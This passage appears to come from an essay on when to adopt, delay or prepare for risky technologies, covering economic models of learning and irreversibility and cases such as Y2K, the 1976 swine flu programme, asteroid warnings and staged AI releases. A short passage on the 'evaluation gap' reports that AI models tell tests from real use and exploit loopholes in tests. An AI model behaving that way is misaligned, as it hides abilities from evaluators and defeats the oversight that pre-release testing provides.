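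Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. Better information cut the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4 when γ was 0.5, but raised it when γ was 2. They then made the problem irreversible by assuming that people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. With this change, consumption fell further when γ was 0.5, to below 2, and now also fell when γ was 1, once the information was good enough. When γ was 2, better information could raise or lower it.

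Even *P* ≥ 2*A* is not always sufficient. Gollier and colleagues show that it is sufficient when the risk is small, when the harm has only two possible sizes, or when utility belongs to a particular family that includes the one above. The prospect of knowing more later is therefore a weak argument on its own for restricting a product now, though it becomes stronger when people can't undo their exposure.

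### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply option value to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Their model has four main assumptions:

- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- It may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and the damage grows with what the technology can do.
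- When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.
- Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors use the technology.

A "disaster" here need not be a catastrophe. Their examples include mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy, and cyberattacks that disrupt production.

A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output this year is greater than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

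*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are a sector's output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so. η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The damage is *d* times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The expression in square brackets is the present value of what the sector would lose by being stuck.

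In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula gives these results for two growth rates of the new technology:

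| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should be very slow, and after the first couple of decades it should be slower for the technology that grows faster, because faster growth makes being stuck much worse. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, but 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Most of the technology's benefits are also far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few decades gives up only a small part of them.

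In this model, the case for gradual adoption is fairly robust, but the result that faster growth is a reason to adopt later is not. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that the same is true when the damage stays fixed instead of growing with the technology, and that adoption is then much faster overall. They think growing damage is more realistic for AI, since a system that writes better can also produce better disinformation.

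The starting probability is also little more than a guess. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubled it to include lesser harms. They ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

In this model, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax its use, or it could keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until the risk has fallen, and let the others use it. Both remedies are restrictions that require the government to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous.

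### If only use reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns just as quickly if nobody uses the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) changes only this assumption and often reaches the opposite recommendation.

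Gans calls their version "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. In the two-period model of learning by doing, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption. That chance is 30% if adoption is 30%, and with no adoption nobody learns whether AI is harmful.

In another case, the technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 70. The net loss from a harmful technology is still 60, but the damage can now come in the first period as well. The chance of harm is again 20%. Full adoption has an expected loss in the first period of 0.2 × 70 − 10 = 4. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, so people who can withdraw will continue only if it is safe. The second period is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which makes the expected total 8 − 4 = 4. In this case people should adopt the technology even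 though they expect it to do more harm than good at first, because they will learn from it.

In general, full adoption is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below

(1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*),

where *b* is the benefit, *d* is the damage and β is the weight given to the second period. Without learning, the limit is *b*/*d*. With the numbers above and equal weight on both periods, learning raises the limit from about 14% to 25%.

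Learning can at most double the limit in this two-period model. If the damage were 10,000 instead of 70, learning would raise the limit only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Releasing a technology to learn about it can therefore make sense when the harms are recoverable, but the chance to learn does little to justify risking a catastrophe, and nothing to justify risking one that would leave nobody to use the lesson.

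When people can't withdraw, they are left with whatever they adopted in the first period. At a 10% chance of harm, they would adopt the technology everywhere if they expected to learn nothing. Since they can learn, they should start with 75% adoption, which limits the damage if they find out the technology is harmful. At a 15% chance, they would not adopt it at all without learning, but they should adopt at about 47% for the information this provides. At 20%, they should not adopt it at all.

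Gans summarises how the chance to learn should change the pace of adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| What reveals the harm | If people can withdraw | If people can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| Research | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

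If people can learn about a technology only by using it, they will know no more about it after a pause in its use than they did before.

But using a technology teaches people about its harms only if somebody notices them. In the example with a 20% chance of harm, full adoption was worth 4 because people were certain to learn whether the technology was harmful. If they noticed the harm only half the time, adoption would be worth −2. It would break even if they noticed the harm two thirds of the time.

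Reporting rules matter more than they might seem to, because without reporting, early release is harder to defend as a way to learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers establish transparency and reporting by leading developers, because researchers need the evidence.

Countries can also learn from one another. If one country adopts a technology early and discovers a harm, the others learn about it without suffering the damage. Gans notes that this tends to produce too little learning, since each country has a reason to let another go first.

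A government that lets people use a technology can still discourage carelessness. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that rules applied after the fact, especially company liability for harm, do better than advance restrictions in many situations. Liability presumably works best for harms a company can afford to compensate. It would do much less to deter a catastrophe whose damages far exceeded what the company could pay.

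### What people can find out before release

Neither model fits every harm. Gans thinks laboratory learning works when something behaves the same way in the test as in the world. Regulators can test drugs, building materials and many physical products before people use them. Testing works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, because a test can find a direct effect but not what happens once everyone has adjusted.

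Gans gives the example of AI in schools. AI may make students' work harder to assess and so weaken their motivation, but over time it may also give them new, more personal ways to learn. A short trial could find the harm and miss the benefit. Conversely, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and then change people's behaviour once it is widely used.

The evidence that Bengio and colleagues collected for AI shows a similar division:

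| Possible harm | Found in tests or experiments | Found in use, or still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, but nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | How far the need for materials and equipment still holds people back |
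| Manipulation | AI can be as effective as people at changing beliefs | Cases exist but are not yet widespread |
| Job losses | Which tasks AI can do | No effect on total employment by late 2025, but some signs of less demand for junior workers in jobs such as writing |

Testing AI models before release is most important for the risk that they help someone make biological weapons, because learning from use could mean learning from an attack. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after tests for this risk were inconclusive. Testing helps least with job losses, because a test of what a system can do shows little about how many workers employers will keep or what new jobs will appear.

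Tests of AI have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

The value of waiting can depend heavily on how likely tests are to catch harm. In the example with damage of 70, people who can learn nothing more should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below about 14%. If the chance starts at 20%, a year of clean results from tests that would catch 80% of harmful technologies lowers it to about 5%, so people can adopt. If the tests would catch only 30%, the same results lower the chance only to 15%, so people would have waited a year and still not have enough evidence to adopt.

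We also learn less from waiting when the technology changes quickly. From two years of research on today's AI systems, we may learn mostly about systems that nobody uses by then. Some of that knowledge, such as better testing methods, will carry over to newer systems, but a good safety record may not. Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves this out, since in it every year without a disaster is equally reassuring, even as the technology grows more capable.

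Testing and use may both reveal little about some harms. Gans doubts that either would be a good guide to whether AI will concentrate economic and political power, and thinks society would need broader institutional changes to deal with such concentration.

When a harm appears only once a technology is in use, people can still choose where to use it first. A hospital could let an AI system schedule appointments before it lets one recommend treatments. This would reveal some problems where mistakes do less harm, although a good record in scheduling is only weak evidence about treatment. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this kind of experiment for future work.

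### Keeping the ability to withdraw

Being able to stop using a technology takes preparation. Acemoglu and Lensman suspect that schools could not stop using language models even if it became clear that the models harmed learning. By then, teachers might have redesigned their courses around them. A school that wanted to be able to stop could continue to set some work without AI and keep its materials for teaching without it.

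Collingridge's suggestions were of this kind. He advised keeping several technical options available so that society would not depend on any one, and preventing technologies from becoming too entrenched. In Genus and Stirling's account, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

Gans likewise recommends paying for research on AI designs that the market neglects. By the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one. Something like this happened with nuclear power, where military requirements, rather than safety and efficiency, shaped the early choice of reactors.

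The value of being able to withdraw depends on discovering the harm in time. In the first example, the ability to withdraw is worth nothing if nobody finds out that the technology is harmful until the damage is done. Preparation that makes the harm smaller, such as better unemployment benefits or stronger computer security, helps even when the harm is discovered too late. Halving the harm from 60 to 30 raises the value of adopting from 6 to 12 when people can't withdraw, but adds nothing when they can withdraw before any damage is done.

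Gans finds that reducing harm and learning by doing are partial substitutes, because people who will suffer less from a mistake gain less from discovering it early. A government that expects a timely warning should therefore spend more on the means to withdraw the technology. If it expects the warning to come late, or thinks people will be unwilling to give it up, it should spend more on reducing harm.

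## What past precautions cost and what they prevented

Past cases are hard to use as evidence of how often early preparation helps, because the harm fails to appear both when preparation works and when the danger was imaginary. People may therefore conclude that successful preparation was never needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox.

When a feared harm doesn't happen, we learn less about whether the danger was real if people prepared thoroughly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, meaning that it would certainly do serious harm if nobody prepared. If people's preparations had a 95% chance of preventing the harm and none occurs, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 49%. If their preparations had a 20% chance of preventing it, the chance falls to 17%. We therefore learn most from places that faced a possible danger and did little about it.

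### The Year 2000 repairs

From the 1960s, programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates or payments. Most officials feared economic disruption from which society could recover, though some people stored food in case civilisation collapsed.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites estimates that Y2K repairs cost 12 billion Australian dollars in Australia and as much as 500 billion US dollars worldwide. Very little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) reports that most of the documented problems in the United States were minor and brief.

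Quiggin's main evidence that the Y2K danger was exaggerated is that countries that did little to prepare also had few problems. Italy's official co-ordinating body didn't meet until February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. The American and Australian governments had planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems people should have waited and repaired whatever broke ("fix on failure").

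One objection to this comparison is that the spending figures are poor. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* puts British spending at about £20 billion, and explains that the £1.6 million often quoted for the Italian government covered only the running costs of its co-ordinating body. Another objection is that some failures went unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, as saying that people abroad were embarrassed about their problems and kept quiet. A third comes from the head of New Zealand's Year 2000 commission, who told Barton, a journalist, that countries such as Russia and Vietnam depended much less on technology.

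Quiggin thinks this last point is absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. Countries with older computers should also have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old programs.

A better objection is that countries shared the repairs. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies sent corrections to customers worldwide, so even people who did nothing benefited. If this gave Italy a 60% chance of avoiding serious harm, its quiet New Year lowers the probability that the danger was real to about 38%, instead of 17%. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have relied on other countries too. That is good advice for one country, but it depends on someone else writing the corrections.

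The United States had over 23 million small businesses, many of them unprepared for the year 2000 date change, but they reported few failures. The president's Year 2000 council suggested that this was because companies fix most faults quickly without telling anyone. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies said they had already had such faults, and the public knew about hardly any of them. Quiggin reasonably takes this as a description of successful "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break.

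Engineers found serious faults when they tested equipment for the Year 2000 problem. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories to 31 December 1999, and the security system locked everyone in or out. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives this example and several others, though Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's Year 2000 work and so has a reason to defend it. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those (4%) had a fault. Kraft considered all the controllers critical because a fault could leave food undercooked. Faults were rare, but Kraft could find them only by checking all 832 controllers.

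Thomas also describes waste. Some suppliers forced customers to buy unnecessary upgrades and refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock in it.

By late 1999 there was strong evidence against a widespread Y2K collapse, but only weak evidence against a few serious accidents. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system by then, so Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. On Gartner's estimate, if ten independent critical failures had been on the way, there was only about a 1% chance that none would come in 1999. If there had been three, the chance was 27%.

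The expected damage can justify repairing some systems early and leaving others. Suppose checking and repairing a system in advance costs $100,000. If an ordinary system's failure would do $200,000 of damage, the repair breaks even at a 50% chance of failure. For a critical system whose failure would do $20 million of damage, it breaks even at 0.5%.

Few managers had a reason to make this distinction. A manager who advised waiting would get little credit for the savings and might face a lawsuit if anything failed, while one who overspent could say that the repairs had worked. Fear of lawsuits therefore gave companies a reason to spend heavily, which weakens an argument reported in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). The chairman of a congressional subcommittee defended the $8 billion or more that federal agencies had spent by pointing out that private companies,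 which could not afford to squander money, had spent heavily too.

The research company IDC estimated that $70 billion was wasted, about a seventh of the highest estimate of total spending, whereas Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. A proper review might have narrowed this range, but Australia's official account of its programme ran to only 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits.

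### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans. A catastrophe like 1918 was possible, but officials also had in mind the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, from which the country had recovered.

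The pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December, after doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by then, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

By mid-December there were 107 reported cases and six deaths. In a fuller count, Schonberger and colleagues (1979) found 532 cases among vaccinated people, 32 of whom died. Some of the 532 would have developed the syndrome anyway. The researchers estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

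Federal, state and local agencies spent about $124 million on the programme. Over 4,100 lawsuits then cost the government roughly another $100 million, including $83 million in compensation.

Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $224 million would have broken even at an 11.5% chance of a pandemic, though a completed programme would have cost more. Scientists had several reasons to think the chance was higher. A new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and new strains typically caused a few cases late in one season before spreading widely the next.

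But British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study in monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

One member of the government's vaccine committee proposed the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed this during a break and decided that the vaccine would reach people too late. In 1957, officials had administered only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

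Whether they were right depends on how much protection would have been lost by vaccinating people later. Suppose making and storing the vaccine cost $135 million, the sum Ford asked Congress for. If late vaccination would have prevented half as much harm as early vaccination, storing the vaccine would never have been the best choice. If it would have prevented 80% as much, storing the vaccine would have been best if the chance of a pandemic was between about 9% and 23%. So the committee needed an estimate of how fast it could distribute the vaccine at least as much as it needed a better forecast of the virus. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed storing the vaccine.

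### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Quiggin criticised a single case, and someone else could pick a different one to defend. Hansen and Tickner tried to avoid such selective choice by collecting every example they could find of government action against a danger that supposedly turned out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the study in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature, interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases involving health or the environment.

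They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases qualified. These are the totals in their list:

| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
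| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were also American. The Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before. The government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. For about 20 years, the Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria. By one estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year.

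Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They admit that sorting the cases involved some subjective judgement and that other researchers might get a different total.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the criteria used in a study of false alarms made it much too easy to classify a risk as "real". In Cox's view, they allowed unproven statistical associations to count as causes and deliberately cautious official assumptions to count as facts. Such criteria can classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

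The Scientific Alliance, in an article on the business site Cambridge Network, calls the European Environment Agency's project "highly political" and objects to the narrow definition of a false alarm. The agency did have a position to defend, since its first volume of case studies, in 2001, had argued for more precaution. That volume included no false alarms. The editors had asked industry for examples and found none suitable, though edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that they named the Year 2000 bug as a future candidate. (The Scientific Alliance is wrong about one detail. It complains that the vaccine scare is listed as unsettled, when Hansen and Tickner rejected the link to autism and left the case out because no regulator had acted.)

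The result depends heavily on how unsettled cases are treated. A case counted as a false alarm only if there was fairly strong evidence of safety, which is hard to get for any substance. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, there would be 36 false alarms out of 88, or 41%.

The cases came from people who were complaining about excessive regulation, so neither 4 nor 36 out of 88 is the rate at which precaution goes wrong. To find that rate, researchers would need a sample of all precautionary measures, chosen without knowing how they turned out. The review does show that many of the examples critics use are poor ones. It provides less evidence about preparation because it excluded decisions to study a risk further, although two of its four false alarms, the vaccine and the extra corn, were forms of preparation.

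### Limits on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Such a catastrophe was possible, but few people expected one. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

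In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with limits that depended on the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists also advised against a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976, began to relax them substantially within about three years, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

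The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its limits on recombinant DNA research partly because its researchers had tested the danger directly. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself.

As with Italy, the experience after the limits loosened is evidence of how large the danger was. If it had been large, scientists should have seen some harm once they were doing many more experiments with much weaker precautions. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments without a reported incident. So the original fear was probably exaggerated, although nobody could have known this in 1975.

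The limits delayed some research, including work on tumour viruses, and required expensive laboratories. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the limits did not delay biotechnology for long. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American patients could buy it in the early 1980s. Berg believed that the scientists' openness had earned them public trust and prevented harsher laws. His claim is hard to test, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, still halted some of the experiments for several months.

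### Japan's nuclear plants

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan closed its nuclear reactors one by one. By May 2012 all of them were offline, and only two ran again in the next three years. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared Japanese regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The economists estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the country's population.

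They compare this with the deaths from the accident. About 1,232 people died as a result of the evacuation, and one projection put eventual radiation deaths at about 130. The evacuation was itself partly a precaution, so most of these deaths came from people's response to the radiation.

The closures were meant to prevent another accident, so the comparison alone doesn't prove they were a mistake. If the rest of the country responded as the cities did, higher prices caused about 4,600 deaths. If another accident would have killed 10,000 people, the closures would have saved lives overall only if they removed at least a 46% chance of one in those years. If it would have killed 100,000, the threshold is about 5%. These estimates leave out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would count further against the closures. A government that still wanted the reactors closed could have prevented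 some of the deaths by helping poorer households with their heating bills.

### Encryption that quantum computers can't break

A large effort to move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers is still under way. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems, such as finding the factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them. Nobody knows when one will exist, but spies can copy encrypted messages today and store them until then. Society would probably recover from the resulting thefts and disruption, but the loss of secrecy would be permanent.

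The cryptographer Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers*, gives a simple test of whether there is still time to prepare. Let *x* be the number of years that secrets must last, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until the machine arrives. People are already too late to protect all their secrets if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 8, and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. Since 10 + 8 is 18, the hospital should have started three years ago. A record that it sends in year 7 still uses the old encryption and must stay secret until year 17, but a spy who copied it can read it in year 15. Everything the hospital sends between years 5 and 8 has this problem. If the replacement took only 5 years, or if the records had to stay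 secret for only 7, starting now would be just in time.

Fixing systems only after they fail would be a poor strategy for encryption, even if it was right for most computers in 1999, because a company can repair a payroll program after it fails but can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied. It is also unknown when a quantum computer might break current encryption. In 2015 Mosca estimated a 50% chance that one would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, by 2031.

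The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called in 2016 for cryptographic methods that could withstand quantum computers, and published its first three standards in August 2024. Starting early left time to discover bad designs. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a method then still under consideration, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Organisations can reduce the risk from relying on a flawed new method by using old and new encryption together, so that an attacker has to break both.

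A 2022 White House memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving most American government systems. In 2025 British officials advised organisations to find out by 2028 which of their systems need replacing, move the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035. If the hospital's numbers applied to a whole government, these dates would be too late to protect some secrets, so the order in which it replaces systems matters as much as the final deadline.

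In 2024 the White House estimated that switching to quantum-resistant encryption would cost American civilian agencies about $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035. If the switch would prevent 90% of a $200 billion loss, it breaks even at about a 4% chance that a suitable quantum computer arrives in time to cause that loss. The first step, listing where each organisation uses encryption, costs far less and would be useful even if no such computer were ever built. The list would help people replace any encryption method that proved weak, including any affected by the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026. The disclosure of those weaknesses is now in dispute.

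If the machine comes late and everyone is ready, people will probably say that this money was wasted too.

### Two staged releases

AI companies have sometimes delayed the full release of a model in case people misused it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the largest one for fake news, impersonation and spam, which are recoverable harms. OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

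By then the delay no longer protected much. In August two graduate students released their own copy of the full model, which they said anyone could reproduce with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse. As with recombinant DNA, the lack of evident harm after the model became available is better evidence, and it suggests that this particular model was not very dangerous. The delay held up outside researchers' access by as much as nine months, but it gave OpenAI and its partners time to study misuse and build tools that could detect the model's writing.

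Anthropic had stronger reasons to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 than OpenAI had for its restriction in 2019, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. OpenAI had mostly gained time to study the problem, whereas Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

That June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. The jump strengthens the case for keeping the model from criminals, who can attack known flaws that organisations have been slow to repair. It is less clear how much Project Glasswing helped defenders discover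 new ones.

If the trend continued, other developers would have similar models within about seven months, so the restriction could only have provided a short delay. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June. Anthropic added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, which let most people use the new model while limiting dangerous uses.

Nobody can yet say how many attacks the restriction prevented. A fair estimate would compare how quickly the selected organisations repaired their flaws with how quickly similar organisations outside the programme did. Anthropic could make that comparison easier by publishing the dates.

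### Cheap measures and costly ones

The smaller precautions in these cases did little damage when the fear turned out to be exaggerated. The label on saccharin and the nine-month delay for GPT-2 were easy to end. The Year 2000 repairs and the Japanese closures were far more expensive, the closures also led to deaths, and none of these losses could be reversed.

A government can reverse a policy without reversing its effects. Ford's programme cost only about $3 per person vaccinated, excluding the lawsuits, and officials stopped it within three months, but they could not undo the injections already given. Japan could also have restarted its reactors at any time, but that would not have helped people who had already died of cold. Before calling a measure reversible, a government should ask what effects would remain if it cancelled the measure a year later.

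The record is weaker evidence that cheap measures prevent much harm. In most of these cases the danger was small or never arrived, so they mainly show what a mistake costs. The cases are also famous, and people may remember an expensive mistake better than a cheap success. Thomas describes a less famous case from 1996, when an aluminium plant shut down because its control system failed on the last day of the leap year, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania got a warning in time and switched to manual control, which saved millions of dollars.

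Cheap steps can also be too small for the danger. Listing the systems that use old encryption protects no messages until somebody replaces that encryption, and a stored vaccine is no use if it arrives after the epidemic. In both cases the cheap step is worth most when it shortens the expensive one. If the hospital's list cut the time needed to replace its encryption from 8 years to 5, the hospital would meet Mosca's test without knowing any more about when a quantum computer will arrive.

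## Whether the public should be told of an uncertain risk

Telling people about a possible harm usually costs less than any other form of preparation, so the debate is mostly about its side effects. Supporters of disclosure argue first from consent. People who might lose their savings in a wave of cyberattacks bear that risk whether or not they know about it, but they can't object to it or vote on it if officials keep it secret. Voters are also unlikely to support research on a danger they have never heard of.

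People who know about a risk can adapt in ways that a government could not arrange for them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attack will wipe a household's files. A backup is then worth up to $100 to a household that values its files at $10,000, but at most $5 to one that values them at $500. Officials don't know what each household would lose, but they can publish the probability and let people work out how much a backup is worth to them.

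Opponents of telling the public worry that a warning will frighten people needlessly and make them ignore the next one. It might also distract them from current harms or help attackers find weaknesses.

### When to warn of an asteroid

Few fields have written down in advance how likely a harm must be before anyone announces it. Asteroid defence has. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks dangerous asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would try to deflect one. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets three thresholds:

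| Step | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Governments start planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late for anyone to act. It is also a number the public and governments can understand. The 20-metre limit is low because the asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people, even though it was only about 18 metres across.

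Planning for a space mission starts at a lower probability of impact than planning for an evacuation because a mission works best with decades of notice, and drawing up options for one costs little compared with flying it. Evacuation planning can start later, and it is of little use until astronomers can say roughly where the asteroid would land. They can do that better once the chance of impact has passed 10%.

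### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real test in January 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December, and astronomers at first gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. By 27 January, three orbit-computing centres had independently calculated that the chance had passed 1%. Two days later the network sent out its first warning outside an exercise.

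IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the chance of impact as 1.3% and the size as 40–90 metres. An impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away, which would be terrible for a city but something the world could recover from. The notice also forecast that by the time the asteroid faded from view in April, the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1%.

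The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two or three days later. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%.

Good measurements often make the estimated chance of an impact rise and then suddenly fall, which can look like a blunder. As a simplified example, suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. The chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better measurements shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If further measurements shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

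If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 in 100 warnings issued at 1.3% will end without an impact. Most will also end without a more serious alarm. The chance that a 1.3% estimate ever reaches 10% is at most 13%, because a tenth of the asteroids that reach 10% will hit, and if more than 13% got that far, more than 1.3% of all the asteroids would hit. So 2024 YR4 doesn't show that the threshold for warnings is too low.

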